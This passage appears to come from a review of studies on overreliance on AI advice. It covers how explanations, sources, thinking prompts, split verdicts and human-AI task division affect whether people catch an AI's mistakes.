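Fok and Weld support their proposal with 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanations let people verify the answer, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but it is not an independent test of their idea because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public.

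Lending is a hard case for the proposal, because no explanation lets a loan officer verify that an applicant will repay. Fok and Weld imagine two identical applications that get the same advice from the AI. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so by the usual definition it was appropriate to follow the AI the first time and inappropriate the second. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the officer followed the AI's advice or her own judgment, whichever was more likely to be right given what she knew. An explanation might still let her check part of the decision, for instance by comparing the salary the model used with the applicant's payslip.

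### When checking is worth the effort

People may skip a check they could easily make. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right.

A simple calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*, a correct answer is worth *b*, and checking costs effort worth *c* but always leads to the correct answer. Accepting the advice gives *pb* on average, while checking gives *b* − *c*, so checking is worthwhile if

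*c* < (1 − *p*) · *b*

If an AI is right 80% of the time and the reward is 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If the reward is one cent, checking is worth at most a fifth of a cent. An explanation encourages checking if it reduces the effort of checking.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. An AI suggested one of four exits from a maze and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the route it marked passed through a wall.

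| What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a marked route | The route reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 × 50 squares, but not clearly in smaller ones |
| Route marked on the maze or written out ("left, up, right") | People overrelied more with written directions |
| Colour of the route after it crossed a wall | When it turned blue, none of the 15 people accepted a wrong exit |
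| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer | People overrelied less for 50 cents |
| Pay that people would give up to have an explanation | They gave up more in harder mazes, and more for a marked route than for written directions |

In the smallest mazes, the exit was easy to find, so the marked route saved people little work. Written directions contained the same information as the marked route, but they were so hard to follow that they did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation.

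The experiments support the account well, but mazes are an unusually favorable test of it. Some participants enjoyed the puzzles, and every wrong route contained a visible error, such as a line through a wall. A loan model's mistakes are seldom as easy to see.

The calculation also implies that people have less reason to check a more accurate system. If the AI is right 99% of the time, checking for a 50-cent reward is worth only half a cent of effort. This may be why the recruiters in Buijsman's example spent less time on their decisions when they had the more accurate system.

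### Making people think first

Designers can also make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this. Some people had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. The AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and estimated how much carbohydrate each replacement would save. When the AI was wrong, it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrates, so people could have caught the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

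| | No AI | Advice and explanation | Advice, explanation and a prompt to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The prompts more than tripled the share of people who got the right ingredient on meals where the AI's advice was wrong, but people without any AI still did much better on those meals. Accuracy over all meals hardly changed, which suggests the prompts also led people to reject some correct advice.

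People found the system more complex with the prompts. They also trusted and liked it slightly less on average, but these differences were not statistically significant. The more someone trusted or liked the system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong.

The prompts also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than they helped others. Among people who enjoy it, the share who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

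### Sources and contradictions

A language model usually explains an answer by arguing for it, whether or not the answer is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links to sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

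In the experiment, people also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. If a model says that Paris has not hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, then lists three Games in Paris and two in Tokyo, a reader who knows nothing about the Olympics can see that something is wrong. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and a reader who looks only for contradictions will miss errors in a consistent explanation.

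The benefit of sources may also depend on their quality. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in Kim and colleagues' experiment clicked on sources only 22–28% of the time, and that the researchers had vetted the sources for accuracy.

Warren and colleagues made evidence easier to reach by putting two documents on the same screen as the AI's verdict. Their 208 participants looked at eight claims, one of which was that a windmill can never generate the energy used to build it. For each claim, they chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. This time 64% of people opened both documents for every claim. They used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong.

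Explaining the verdict or the AI's uncertainty made no significant difference to these rates. But fewer people opened all the documents when they were given an explanation (55% and 57% for the two kinds) than when they weren't (83%). Since everyone could see the evidence, the experiment can't show how much the evidence itself improved their judgment.

People who trusted the AI more used the evidence less. The correlation was −0.29, so trust accounted for about 8% of the variation in how often they used it. Trust may have made some people skip the documents, but reading the documents could also have lowered trust, since one participant described losing trust after seeing the AI contradict its evidence. Evidence can also mislead people. The researchers had hidden the documents' sources, and some people found the documents more credible simply because they contained statistics.

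### Splitting the advice

A system that combines several kinds of information could also show what it concluded from each. If a used-car adviser rates the price as fair based on the photographs but too high based on the mileage and equipment, the buyer might look more closely. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people, who judged whether German used-car listings were reasonably priced. The AI was right 75% of the time, both when its two partial verdicts agreed and when they disagreed.

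| | Overall verdict only | Partial verdicts shown too |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Rejected wrong advice, partial verdicts agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Rejected wrong advice, partial verdicts disagreed | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Splitting the advice made people worse at rejecting errors. They took agreement between the two verdicts as confirmation, although both came from the same language model and their agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. Disagreement, which the researchers had expected to warn people, had almost no effect. People might learn to use this warning in a system whose partial verdicts disagree more often when it is wrong, but these participants never found out which answers were correct.

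Written explanations did less harm. With them, participants followed right advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time, down from 40.0%, but that change was not significant. Even the group that saw both explanations and partial verdicts was right only 66.9% of the time. Its members got no new evidence about the car from the screen, and they would have done better by always following the AI.

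### When the AI is more capable than the checker

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found no sign that more capable models write explanations that are easier to check. They measured how accurately raters judged whether an answer was right after reading the model's justification. They divided answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether a rater could judge it correctly without the justification, then averaged the raters' accuracy across the groups. A rater who accepted every answer would score 0.5.

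Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to score lower, mainly because of wrong answers. The researchers also followed two small models through training. Raters missed some of the wrong maths answers from one of them, Tulu3.1-8B, when they saw only the answer. At one stage of training, they caught 72% of those errors after reading the model's justifications. After the model was trained further to produce text that people prefer, they caught 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent writing had removed signs of error. The raters in these comparisons were all language models. In a separate study of 40 maths answers, their judgments agreed only moderately with those of 19 students.

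Rewriting the justifications helped raters only when it added new information, either from comparing several attempts at the same problem or from outside fact-checking.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Google DeepMind researchers Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested giving people only the cases where they could improve on the AI's judgments. An AI and human raters checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

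The researchers then gave people different kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. Search results and quotations from web pages raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and did not reduce it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments, as in a debate, made no significant difference in either case.

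The combined system was right 91.3% of the time when raters had quotations to help them. Some of that gain may come from practice, because people who had done the task before could take part.

This arrangement leaves the AI's confident mistakes unchecked. The reported figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of the sentences it kept, roughly three-quarters of the remaining errors. People could look for some of these mistakes by checking a random sample of the sentences it kept, but they are less accurate than the AI on those sentences, so they would also reject many correct verdicts.

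A developer could instead require the AI to produce something people can check. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) tested the effect of this requirement on 120 tasks. A system that only had to give answers solved 93, while one that also had to produce a verifiable result solved 68. However, systems that met the requirement solved seven tasks that the answer-only system never did. Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A user with 93 correct answers and 27 wrong ones doesn't know which are which, but if checking reliably identifies the 68 correct solutions, a user can act on them safely.

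### What experts can check

Checking an answer requires knowing what a correct one would look like. Everybody knows that a route can't pass through a wall, but to check a highlighted area on a prostate scan, Fok and Weld note, a person has to know where the prostate is and how darkness in the image relates to tumours. A patient can still check whether the report gives his age correctly, whether it contradicts itself, and whether a cited guideline contains the quoted sentence, but he can't tell whether the guideline applies to someone with his other illnesses.

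Even in the used-car experiment, people who knew more about cars rejected more of the wrong advice. But the people best able to check an explanation may also need it least. Zhu and colleagues' students, who had passed a maths test, judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the model's reasoning and 80.9% with it. In Jain and colleagues' study, the accuracy of raters working without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% with practice. After that, quotations no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made the raters less accurate.

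These groups were students and online workers, not professionals, and neither study compared experts with lay people directly. A cancer specialist may still benefit from a quotation she hasn't read, such as one reporting a new trial result. The same quotation helps a patient mainly if someone he trusts can tell him whether it applies to his case.
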